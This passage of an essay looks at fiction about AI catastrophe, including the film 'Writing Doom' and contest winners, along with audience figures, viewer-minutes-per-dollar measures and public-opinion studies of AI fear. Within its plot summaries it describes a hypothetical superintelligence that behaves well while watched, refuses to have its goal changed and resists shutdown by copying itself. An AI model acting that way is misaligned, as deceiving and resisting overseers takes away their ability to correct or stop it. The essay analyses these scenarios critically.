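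Max's first example is chess. A chess program is trained to maximize its probability of winning. A program with much broader abilities might find that it could raise this probability slightly by taking over the world's computers and electricity. Hospitals would lose power, food supplies would fail and millions would starve. (Max also says, wrongly, that chess has more board positions than the universe has atoms. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The number of possible games does exceed the number of atoms.) A colleague points out that a chess program is unlikely to do this, so Max swaps chess for curing cancer and gets the same result. When someone suggests making happiness the goal and defining it as dopamine, Max imagines a trillion caged rats on heroin.

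The sceptics then object, as Rhizome's essay did about the paperclip machine, that anything that clever would know what people had meant. Gail returns to the genes, which "meant" people to have babies. People understand this and still use condoms. Max adds that people only give a modern AI a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down during training, so it could seem to share their values without doing so. The film therefore includes both a badly specified goal and a wrongly learned one, which few stories do, and it covers the second in only a few lines.

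To show why watching the machine might not help, Max describes a five-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is cleverer than the child and knows the child is watching. The dishonest ones will behave well, and they have an advantage because an honest adult won't let the child have ice cream for dinner every night. This is the treacherous turn again, but here the people choosing may also prefer the wrong candidate.

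Someone complains that the others are anthropomorphizing again, because a machine can't be evil. Gail replies that it doesn't have to be, borrowing Stephen Hawking's example that people who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants that live there. Someone later makes the same complaint, saying that the machine has no survival instinct, and is answered with Omohundro's argument about being switched off.

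Finally, the writers play a game they use to work out plots, in which one team plays humanity and the other plays the superintelligence. Humanity asks to change the machine's goal, and the machine refuses. Humanity tries to change it by force, but there are already a million copies. Humanity then decides to turn off the electricity everywhere, and Max asks how anyone would persuade the whole world to do that at the same moment, against an enemy nobody can see. When asked how the machine would kill everyone, Max doesn't know, just as Max doesn't know how a chess program will win its next game but knows that it will.

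Yudkowsky and Soares defended the story of Sable in much the same way. The chess comparison makes the ending sound more certain than it is. Chess programs have beaten people in many games with fixed rules and every piece in view, but there is no record of superintelligences competing against governments. Shepherd has the other characters object that Max's side keeps falling back on the same argument, and Max concedes that the arguments are fuzzy and that maybe it won't happen.

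Because the heroes have no way to win, the head writer phones the producers, who agree to "drop the super" and have a normal AI story. Max suggests setting the season in the present and making it about people trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before they know how to control it. Shepherd neatly solves what Bostrom called good-story bias by making a film about writers who run into it.

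For the machine in "Writing Doom", the answers to the three questions are no, yes and yes. But the characters explain its lack of human motives almost entirely through human feelings. Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that made him want to kill, people love music although they didn't evolve to, and destroying humanity might be "like music" to the machine. These comparisons are about keeping a goal, but a viewer could easily take them to be about enjoyment. In a blog post titled *Writing Doom*, Pluimers (2025) quotes viewer comments that reflect both readings. One praises the film for having "no silly terminators", only a machine that puts all resources towards its goals. Another cites the music line and worries that machines might farm people for pleasure. Pluimers picked comments that seemed interesting, so they can't show which reading is more common.

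### What else won, and what the judges disliked

About half of the 13 works the institute honoured in 2024 are stories, simulations or imagined documents from the future. The rest mainly explain the subject directly. They include a video interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a video that uses LEGO animation.

In Karl von Wendt's "The Great Plan", a president announces the Great Plan to an ecstatic crowd. The people who have to carry it out begin to wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody may ask questions about it. A superintelligent AI is behind the plan, but von Wendt never reveals what the plan is for. The audience can't tell whether the AI's goal is harmful, harmless or good, so the second of the three questions can't be answered. The danger is that people can no longer check which it is. One judge, Alexis Harrell, who had studied narrative and AI ethics,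 liked being left to wonder.

Ramiro Castro's animated video guide for beginners, which received an honourable mention, is much closer to the paperclip maximizer. It turns the footballer Messi into a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival, although it means no harm. The judge Elise Racine thought this exaggerated example explained the risk clearly.

The contest rewarded works in which machine consciousness doesn't matter, but it also gave $10,000 to *ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel featuring a machine with an inner life. In 2052, Captain Zara is returning from Mars, nine months' travel from home. Through a "mindlink", she talks to Sarvajña, which its creators call a "sentient ASI [artificial superintelligence] agent", about subjects including sentience. An accompanying guide helps teachers use the book in class. The judges' published comments don't object to the machine's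 sentience. Harrell wrote that readers expect some sensationalism from a comic and that most of the book's information builds on real advances. Sofia Pires, another judge, found it plausible but worried that readers might not always know which character was speaking.

Games did less well. In *Ctrl+Cmd*, made by seven people in the Philippines, the player runs a technology company and balances the power of its AI against the effects on society. Justin Liang, who led responsible-AI work in Google's hardware division, enjoyed playing it but couldn't work out how risks led to harms. Almost all technological progress seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity. Such unclear cause and effect is a serious fault in a game meant to teach, and *Universal Paperclips* avoids it because the player always knows why the number went up.

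The judges complained most often about length. Eddy Altmann struggled to stay engaged with an animated introduction to the subject that lasted an hour and 20 minutes. Liang thought a film of more than 34 minutes could be cut by more than half without losing much substance. Beatrice Erkers wanted the same film to last between seven and twelve minutes, but she doubted that people would sit through a different video of only nine minutes, because it had no colour. "Writing Doom" won the grand prize despite being more than twice as long as Erkers's upper limit, so the problem may have been the films' content more than their length.

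### An essay to illustrate

The third contest was based on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, which argues that humanity should "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence. The Keep the Future Human Creative Contest took entries in November 2025 and offered more than $100,000 for digital works that engaged with the essay's main ideas and motivated people to act on them. Each work could take no more than 20 minutes to experience. Entrants could also submit a plan for finding an audience and compete for a $500 grant to carry it out.

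The contest received more than 300 entries, and the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) describes the five grand-prize winners. Three are games, although no game had won money in 2024. *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a board game in which two players cooperate to find four ways of containing an AGI before six disasters happen. Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game* makes the player an "AI Policy Czar" with seven decisions to make and six possible futures. In Nick Shapiro's *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs an AI start-up whose breakthroughs help humanity while its systems grow more autonomous, general and intelligent, until they approach AGI. The other two winners are a 3D animation by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder about the race to build AGI, and Vaibhav Jain's "The Button", a short story told by an alignment researcher who works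 at a leading laboratory and is terrified that it will succeed.

As the institute describes them, none of the five works depends on a machine waking up. They also focus less than "Writing Doom" on the machine's goals, because the essay is about what people should do. Players of these games act as the regulators and founders who might stop the machine, whereas in *Universal Paperclips* the player is the machine. In "The Button," the character who feels fear is human.

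One entry, *When the Machines Remembered Us* (Adekoya, 2025), brings machine feeling back as the solution. An economist in Lagos in 2050 looks back on how the world moved from near-chaos to cooperation once AI systems began to show compassion. The hope is similar to that in *WALL-E*.

### Fables for $3,000

The AI Fables contest was much smaller. A fiction writer organised it through an online forum in 2023. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for stories of under 6,000 words that would help people understand the issues around AI. According to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*, the contest received between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how they are counted.

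First prize went to Richard Ngo's "The King and the Golem", a story about trust and how hard it is to verify that anyone or anything deserves it. The organisers liked its hint that trusting nothing also has consequences. Alexander Wales came second with "The Oracle and the Agent", in which following a better decision-maker is easy and each decision is reasonable, but small mistakes and inconsistencies lead to calamity. A writer called dr_s came third with two stories. One uses a boy among lions to show a gap in intelligence, and the other retells the magic mirror as a problem of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

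Fables suit stories about AI catastrophe without machine awakening because nobody asks when a golem, oracle or magic mirror became conscious, and readers who meet one already expect a wish to go wrong. Fables are less good at explaining how an engineer might end up with such a thing.

### Do these contests reward messages over art?

A campaigning organisation that runs a contest can be suspected of buying propaganda, and the rules do a lot to support that suspicion. In 2024 the institute told entrants that a work was very unlikely to succeed if it conveyed the risks weakly. Artistic quality was not one of the three criteria. The institute recommended some reading by people who doubt the danger, but it did so because audiences might be sceptical and entrants might want to answer them. Before the contest, FAD Magazine printed an announcement in which Aguirre called art a powerful tool for education.

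The 2025 rules improved the treatment of artistic quality but made the judging less independent. "Creative execution" became one of the three criteria, and scientific accuracy was no longer one. The 2024 panel had included only one member of the institute's staff, its communications director. The 2024 announcement had called Aguirre a judge, but Aguirre isn't among the nine on the final list. In 2025, Aguirre and colleagues judged works about Aguirre's own essay, partly on whether they would motivate people to further its ideas, so even a brilliant story in which building AGI turns out to be a good decision would have had trouble winning.

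The judges' comments from 2024 are more mixed. The judges praised scripts, drawings and production, but usually because good craft keeps an audience listening. Pires called the script of "Writing Doom" amazing and immediately added that it covers so many issues. The institute said it gave the extra $20,000 because the film delivered the contest's key message while being "striking and entertaining". Harrell's remark about enjoying the unexplained plan is one of the few about something that makes a story better without making the lesson clearer. The institute published comments only on the works it honoured, so readers can't tell whether the judges turned down better art with a vaguer message.

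The accuracy criterion might have stopped the contest from rewarding inaccurate entries that supported its message, but only if the judges could catch mistakes. Most of the nine judges came from communications, ethics, policy or compliance, and Max's error about chess positions got through. That error is trivial, but a judge who already accepted the institute's view of the danger would have found it harder to notice a larger one, such as making the machine's victory seem as certain as a chess program's.

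Other organisers also want stories to have a point. Those who ran AI Fables gave a lesson about AI for nearly every winner, as anyone judging fables probably would. Optimists commission fiction too. Kelley (2026) reports in *Future Vision XPRIZE* that a contest for hopeful science-fiction trailers drew more than 2,500 entries, about 14 times as many as *Superintelligence Imagined*. In September, Google presented the winner on its blog in *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026).

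The objection is right about what these contests select for, but that doesn't make the results bad. "Writing Doom" is full of message, and it works because Shepherd gave good lines to the people who disagree with Max. Shepherd's account of writing a later film, *Seat at the Table*, better shows the drawback of starting from a message. In the film, a girl visits her father's AI company and imagines its flagship system as a polite, clever child. Shepherd thinks that AI stories, including "Writing Doom", tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from doing anything. The early drafts of the new film concentrated on the risks, and the writing became muddled. It improved only after Shepherd remembered taking up the subject because it was interesting, not just because it was important.

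## How many people do these works reach, and who are they?

"Writing Doom", which won the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest, had about 507,000 views on YouTube roughly a year after its release. That is a lot for a half-hour video of people talking in a room. A video about *AI 2027* had more than 17 times as many views by the end of 2025.

### Players, viewers and buyers

*Universal Paperclips* had 450,000 players in its first 11 days, most of whom finished the game, Wired reported. By the following spring the total was about 1.2 million by Lantz's count, according to *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018), an article about tedious games. The game therefore gained about 41,000 players a day at first and about 5,000 a day over the next five months. *50 Years of Text Games* gives a total of two million but no date for it. The game saves progress in the player's browser, so someone who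 started again on another computer may count twice.

The largest recent audience watched a video about *AI 2027* and may never have read the story itself. In "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", the presenter Aric Floyd retells and explains the story. It was the first long video from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watching by December 2025. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that the video had passed 10 million views by March 2026.

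Those views should be counted separately from the scenario's readers. The story itself seems to have helped, because other videos about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, including one from the BBC World Service and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan that got 8.1 times her average audience. AI in Context's next video, about a real event in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views by December. Messinger thinks people shared it less and that a second video from a new channel is less exciting anyway, so the difference in views doesn't show only the effect of fiction versus fact.

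Sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are harder to establish, and only the middle part of the book is fiction. MIRI (2025) reports that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list. A LessWrong discussion, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, adds that this was the combined print and e-book list, and that the book ranked eighth among hardcovers. One reader there asked how many copies sold the ranking implied, since the book had few Amazon reviews.

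*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably sold fewer than 3,700 hardcovers in the United States in its second week on sale, which ended on September 27, 2025. It isn't on that week's list of the 25 bestselling new hardcovers in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), which uses figures from the sales tracker Circana BookScan. The last book on the list, *Guinness World Records 2026*, sold 3,694 copies, and the first, Kamala Harris's memoir, sold 170,124. The estimate leaves out e-books, audiobooks and other countries, and it doesn't cover the first week, when pre-orders are normally counted.

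MIRI says producing and promoting the book cost far more than any income from it, and that the book was never meant to make money. Interviews and other appearances by Yudkowsky and Soares have had millions of views. More people have probably heard them talk about the book than have read the story of Sable.

### Next to a blockbuster

*Terminator 2* took about $205 million in cinemas in the United States and Canada. Dividing that by the average ticket price in 1991, $4.21, gives nearly 49 million tickets. *WALL-E* took about $224 million there in 2008, when the average ticket price was $7.18, which gives 31 million tickets. The table multiplies each audience by the time each person spent.

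| Work | Audience | Time each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2*, US and Canadian cinemas | 49 million tickets | 137 minutes | 111 million |
| *WALL-E*, US and Canadian cinemas | 31 million tickets | 98 minutes | 51 million |
| *Universal Paperclips* | 2 million players | 1 hour (a guess) | 2 million |
| AI in Context's *AI 2027* video | 8.9 million views | 9.4 minutes | 1.4 million |
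| "Writing Doom" | 507,000 views | 9 minutes (a guess) | 76,000 |

People spent about 80 times as long watching *Terminator 2* as watching the *AI 2027* video, even before counting other countries, television and home video. The film's total is a little misleading, because the speech about Skynet becoming self-aware lasts about a minute and much of the rest is chases. *WALL-E*, in which nothing wakes up and rebels, still reached tens of millions of people, but not many of them would think of it as a film about the risks of AI.

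*Universal Paperclips* does better than one might expect from a plain page of text. An hour per player is a cautious guess, since How-To Geek says the game might take several. But players learned nothing during some of those hours. Wired's reporter spent hours unable to release the HypnoDrones for lack of memory, until Lantz explained how to cheat by typing a command into the browser. Lantz blamed the design and said a lot of people had got stuck the same way.

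### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Time is also the basis of a measure that Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed in September 2025. Chen works at Manifund, which funds charitable projects, including videos on AI safety, and Abramovitch helps to decide where some of its money goes. They wanted a common unit for comparing such projects, as global health charities have, and began with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and a video's score is

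views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message ÷ cost.

Multiplying the first three terms gives the plain viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one person watching one minute of video. For "Writing Doom", that is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or about 4.56 million. If the film cost $20,000, that is 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Only the views and the length in that calculation were measured. The one-third is the average that Chen and Abramovitch settled on after talking to creators, and the $20,000 is the contest's grand prize, which may not match what Shepherd spent. In a reply, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a creator whom the ranking covered guesses that the film cost less than $20,000 and perhaps less than $10,000. That guess probably doesn't include a wage for Shepherd.

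The answer depends heavily on these guesses. If viewers watched half the film on average and it cost $10,000, the result is 684 viewer-minutes per dollar. If they watched a fifth, and we count as its cost the $70,000 that the institute gave to all the winners, the result is 39. Even 39 compares well with the benchmarks that Chen and Abramovitch offer. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8. Neither figure includes the cost of making something to show them.

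The *AI 2027* video has much better data. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes. Floyd told Abramovitch that it had cost $126,000, including staff time, and Messinger later put the total at about $160,000, which works out to between 525 and 667 viewer-minutes per dollar. The average view covered 29% of the video, or almost ten minutes. Messinger notes that the channel may not be doing very well on this measure, although one commenter replied that ten minutes is impressive for a video of that length. The average includes both people who watched everything and people who left almost at once. Anyone who watched only the first ten minutes stopped well before either of the scenario's endings.

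### The part of the formula that is opinion

Most of the judgement goes into the other three terms. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It is higher for people who are influential, wealthy or at a turning point in their careers, and Abramovitch suggests it could be as high as a billion for an audience of just the US president. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video has a fidelity of a quarter if you would swap four minutes of it for one minute of Miles.

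Alignment of message is a score from −1 to 1 for how closely a work's message matches the one the person doing the calculation most wants people to hear. It is unrelated to AI alignment. Someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible would give "Writing Doom" a negative score, and for that person every extra viewer would make the film a worse use of money. Chen and Abramovitch acknowledge that this term depends on one's values, and they invite readers to copy their spreadsheet and enter their own.

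Their ratings, which gave Miles's audience a 12 and that of Rational Animations, an animation channel with far more views, a 4, drew objections straight away. They rated his audience higher mainly because nearly everyone they asked to name an AI safety YouTuber said Miles first, and a few people said they had careers in the field partly because of his videos. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* argues that Miles is so well known simply because he was there earliest and is one of the few who show their face. Fame among people who already work on AI safety may therefore be a poor guide to who is watching.

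Some of the factual inputs were also wrong. The same creator pointed out that the ranking had left out about nine-tenths of the viewing time for his short clips and had put their cost at $24,000 instead of $8,000. Correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, above the 150 to 300 that Chen and Abramovitch had given for good channels. He also reported that people watch only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% used in the formula, and that some podcasts pay for advertising that inflates their views.

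The measure is therefore more useful for ruling works out than for ranking them. A film with a large budget and a few hundred views will score badly whatever anyone thinks of its message. But a twofold or threefold difference between "Writing Doom" and another video could come entirely from the guesses.

### Watching and doing

A more basic objection is that minutes are the wrong thing to count. Michael Dickens, a commenter quoted in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, suspects that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch asked in reply when anybody had ever acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. He said a funder is trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

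On May 30, 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI that took 17 seconds. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. By the critic's account of conversations with both organisations, that video led to far fewer emails, which would be fewer than one for every 700 views.

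This is good evidence that viewing figures don't predict action, at least when one video is entirely about sending an email and another mostly explains a subject. It's weaker evidence about understanding, because a person can send a ready-made email in 17 seconds without being able to say what misalignment is, and the people who sent them may have been worried before they watched. Neither video was a drama. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for "Writing Doom" or *Universal Paperclips*, and it isn't obvious what the game's players should be asked to do.

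The critic proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks, but admits this could be short-sighted because some works may be the first step towards a career change that takes years, and they would score zero on a count of emails. He would also give extra credit for original work, and on that basis he rates "Writing Doom" highly. He guesses, without offering data, that one viewing would change a person's mind more than the average of five videos about *AI 2027*.

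About 197,000 people subscribed to AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours video channel, after the *AI 2027* video, or one for every 45 views, and 363,000 clicked "like". But Messinger writes that the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what they do. She writes that reasonable estimates of the value of an hour of viewing range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. In January 2026 she called this the team's biggest open question. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do. For its March video, which retells the story of Sable, it built a web page to help people choose a next step.

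Animal welfare campaigns have the same problem. A commenter from the animal charity evaluator ACE told Messinger that there are many animal welfare documentaries, but still no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

The evidence about what readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did next is a handful of reports from its own publicists. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Under Chen and Abramovitch's formula, a few such readers could count for more than a very large number of ordinary ones. MIRI says it is too early to judge the book's impact with confidence or to know how much of this will turn into action.

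### Were any of them new to the subject?

One enthusiast can account for many views. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* describes how its author got to know *AI 2027* by listening to a podcast interview, reading the scenario along with its audio version, watching one video about it, watching the AI in Context video, and then cutting clips from several more interviews. From his conversations with people who watch AI safety videos, they seem to him to tend to subscribe to all the channels. If he's right, adding up the audiences of five videos on the same story could count much the same people five times.

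Other signs also suggest an audience already familiar with the subject. 80,000 Hours promoted the *AI 2027* video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, most of whom presumably already had some interest in its work. In a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's post launching the channel, one viewer wrote that they had already read *AI 2027* but found the video more emotional.

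Newsletter recipients can't account for most of the audience, though. If every recipient had watched once, they would have made up less than 6% of the 8.9 million views. Messinger also reports that the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time, as it reached viewers beyond the newsletter. In some of the 35,000 comments, viewers insist that language models are only "prediction tools" that can never become superintelligent, which would be surprising from an audience of supporters. So the video very likely reached people outside the field. It is unknown how many of them were new to the argument, because YouTube recommends videos partly based on what people have already watched, and someone with no connection to 80,000 Hours may have seen a dozen other videos about AI.

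It's also unclear how much a newcomer would follow. Messinger and Floyd announced the March video on an effective altruism forum where AI risk comes up often, and two sympathetic commenters there raised doubts. One thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one. The other couldn't tell why Sable's virus stopped where it did, or why the machine then did what it did to humanity.

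My best guess is that *Universal Paperclips* had the largest share of newcomers in its audience. People went to it for a clicker game, often on the advice of games reviewers, and didn't need to have heard of Bostrom. Posters on the TouchArcade forum compared it with other clickers. Its players were therefore more likely than subscribers to an AI safety channel to be new to the subject of AI catastrophe, and also more likely to finish the game without noticing that it was about that subject.

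## Does a machine have to seem conscious before people fear it?

People who haven't heard of Bostrom still come to *Universal Paperclips* or "Writing Doom" with some idea of what makes a machine dangerous. If they fear only machines that seem to feel, a story without an awakening lacks what would have frightened them.

Most Americans don't think AI is conscious yet. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely AI systems were to have subjective experience, a term they used to cover both consciousness and sentience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The public's median estimates were 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The researchers' were 1%, 25% and 70%. The public's mean for 2024 was 16%, so a minority must have given figures much higher than the median. That fits a Sentience Institute survey of 3,500 Americans,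 reported by BroBible, in which a fifth believed that AI was already sentient.

Many people expect consciousness to make AI more dangerous. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among the researchers surveyed, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers didn't think it was necessary for any of the tasks the survey listed. Someone who shares the public's view will find it hard to picture the paperclip machine, which plans better than any human and may feel nothing.

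### The danger in people's own words

Many people express fear of AI when pollsters suggest the danger to them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. We can't tell from either result whether these people were imagining Skynet or something more like the paperclip machine.

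People mention such dangers much less often when unprompted. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, and 4,565 typed an answer. The most common concern was misinformation and mistakes, at 21%, followed by malicious use at 14% and a lack of control and regulation at 12%. Civiqs put another 8% in a category called "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario". Each person was put in only one category, so the 8% leaves out anyone who mentioned a takeover but was more worried about something else.

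The category also combines sentience with autonomy, since Civiqs summarizes the fear as AI becoming "sentient and autonomous" and acting in its own interests. But none of the three answers it quotes mentions feelings or consciousness. One person expects AI to work outside its makers' parameters within 10 to 15 years. Another brings up *Terminator*, but complains that AI is already trying to remove the limits people put on it. So even people who think of Skynet may be thinking more of its behaviour than of its awakening.

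Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, from September 2025, has similar evidence. Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason, and consciousness wasn't among the top four. Of this group, 27% cited the weakening of human skills and connections, and 18% cited AI's effect on accurate information. Another 17%, or about one in ten of all adults, worried about people's ability to control AI. Pew illustrates this worry with an answer about regulators being too slow.

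People also worry more about losing jobs than about extinction. In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, job loss was the top fear of both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on open-ended interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. AIScroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* reports that 26.7% of them raised unreliability and 6.7% raised existential risk. The interviewees chose to use a chatbot, so they may be less afraid of AI than other people.

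Most people don't think of Skynet first when they think of AI, either. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*.

Respondents to these surveys could name a danger, but they weren't asked whether an AI would come to threaten humanity through an awakening or a badly chosen goal. The closest evidence is a quiz on what current AI can do, from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Many Americans knew that AI can't experience genuine emotions. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to take action to avoid being shut down. If that is right, the public has more to learn about what machines can do without feelings, the subject of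 stories like Clippy's and Sable's, than about whether machines have feelings.

### An office assistant named Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that separated the two ideas Civiqs combined. The 2,702 participants, all American adults, read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Depending on the version, Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

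Each version gave seven facts about Corion and a short example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when the breeze cools the room, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays happy for the rest of the day, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home.

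Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with three statements about harm from AI in general, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. The table gives the effects on this rating as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Pauketat and colleagues reported the last two experiments in a different unit, so those figures are converted.

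| Experiment | People | What varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Both | About 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | About 0.11 | No clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. In the first, it raised the average rating by about half a point. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the largest experiment, the figure was 53%.

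When the researchers varied only sentience, it raised perceived harm about as much as autonomy did. It had no clear effect in the two larger experiments, where people also read whether Corion was autonomous. The third experiment comes closest to testing what an awakening adds to a story, because it included both an autonomous Corion with feelings and an autonomous Corion without them. The version with both qualities seemed more threatening than the versions with neither or with feelings alone, but not clearly more threatening than the one with autonomy alone. In the fourth experiment, none of the four versions differed clearly from any other.

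Other research suggests the opposite. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI that could both think and feel frightened people more than one that could do only one of the two. But thinking isn't the same as acting independently, so the study may not have made clear to its readers what the machine was free to do.

### Why a machine with feelings might seem dangerous

Pauketat and colleagues think sentience can frighten people because it leads them to infer autonomy. Participants in the second experiment read nothing about whether Corion could act independently, but those who read about its feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had no feelings. They seem to have inferred its autonomy from its feelings. Participants in the third and fourth experiments had direct information about Corion's autonomy, so they had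 much less reason to guess.

This also fits how people talk about sentience. In one of the pilot studies, researchers asked people to rank the abilities that go with it, and free will and self-awareness came up alongside pain, pleasure and moods. The 59% in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues may have been thinking similarly. A person who says conscious AI would be more dangerous might mean that it would start doing what it wanted.

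The explanation came after the results, though, and there are others. Pauketat and colleagues first suspected that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had confused people in the third experiment. They removed the labels for the fourth, and sentience still made no clear difference. They also point out that ChatGPT came out between the second and third experiments, so news about AI might have changed what people found frightening. The second experiment's result could also have been a fluke, since only 256 people took part. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports the idea that an AI's feelings frighten people because they make it seem more autonomous. A better test would repeat the second experiment with far more people and add a version in which Corion has feelings but explicitly can't act on them.

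Participants who read about a sentient Corion also generally agreed more strongly that robots and AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, although the second experiment's result for respectful treatment fell just short of statistical significance. Autonomy had a similar effect. Such sympathy might make it harder to write a frightening machine, since an audience that believes the machine can suffer may take its side. Many people who watch Bowman disconnect HAL feel sorry for it, even though it has just killed four astronauts.

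### Fear without support for bans

Autonomy didn't raise support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments. Sentience raised it in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth, which looks more like noise than a pattern. An earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite, though, found that describing a robot as autonomous made people more willing to halt robotics research.

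People who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans, but perceived harm rose too little for a matching rise in support to be easy to detect. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.51. If the increase in perceived harm had raised support for bans in line with that correlation, support would have risen by a *d* of about 0.14. It rose by 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from chance among 254 people. In the fourth experiment, the expected increase was only about 0.06, which would be hard to detect even with 1,451 people. The results therefore rule out a large effect on support for bans but not a small one.

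The bans also didn't fit the description well. One of the three statements called for a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an office assistant that reads about the wind. Another was about banning sentient AI. Someone who had become more worried about machines acting on their own might have had no reason to agree with either.

A bigger limitation for fiction is that nothing terrible happens in the story. Corion never deceives anyone, gathers resources or resists being switched off, and its boss is the worst character. The experiments show how people react to an assistant with a certain quality, but not to one that uses that quality to do harm. A catastrophe might frighten people so much that the machine's feelings made no difference, or it might make them look for a motive and find one in those feelings.

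Corion's autonomy also differs from the paperclip machine's, because Corion changes its goal on a whim, which a paperclip maximizer would never do. These experiments therefore tested independence and feeling, but not competent pursuit of a goal.

### Human-like words and explicit warnings

Even in a story without an awakening, it is hard to describe the machine without verbs like "wants" and "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects what people believe about AI. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

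In one experiment, 718 people read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like Netflix. The packets covered the same content, but half used human-like wording and half used neutral wording. For example, people read either that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible for harm caused by AI, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

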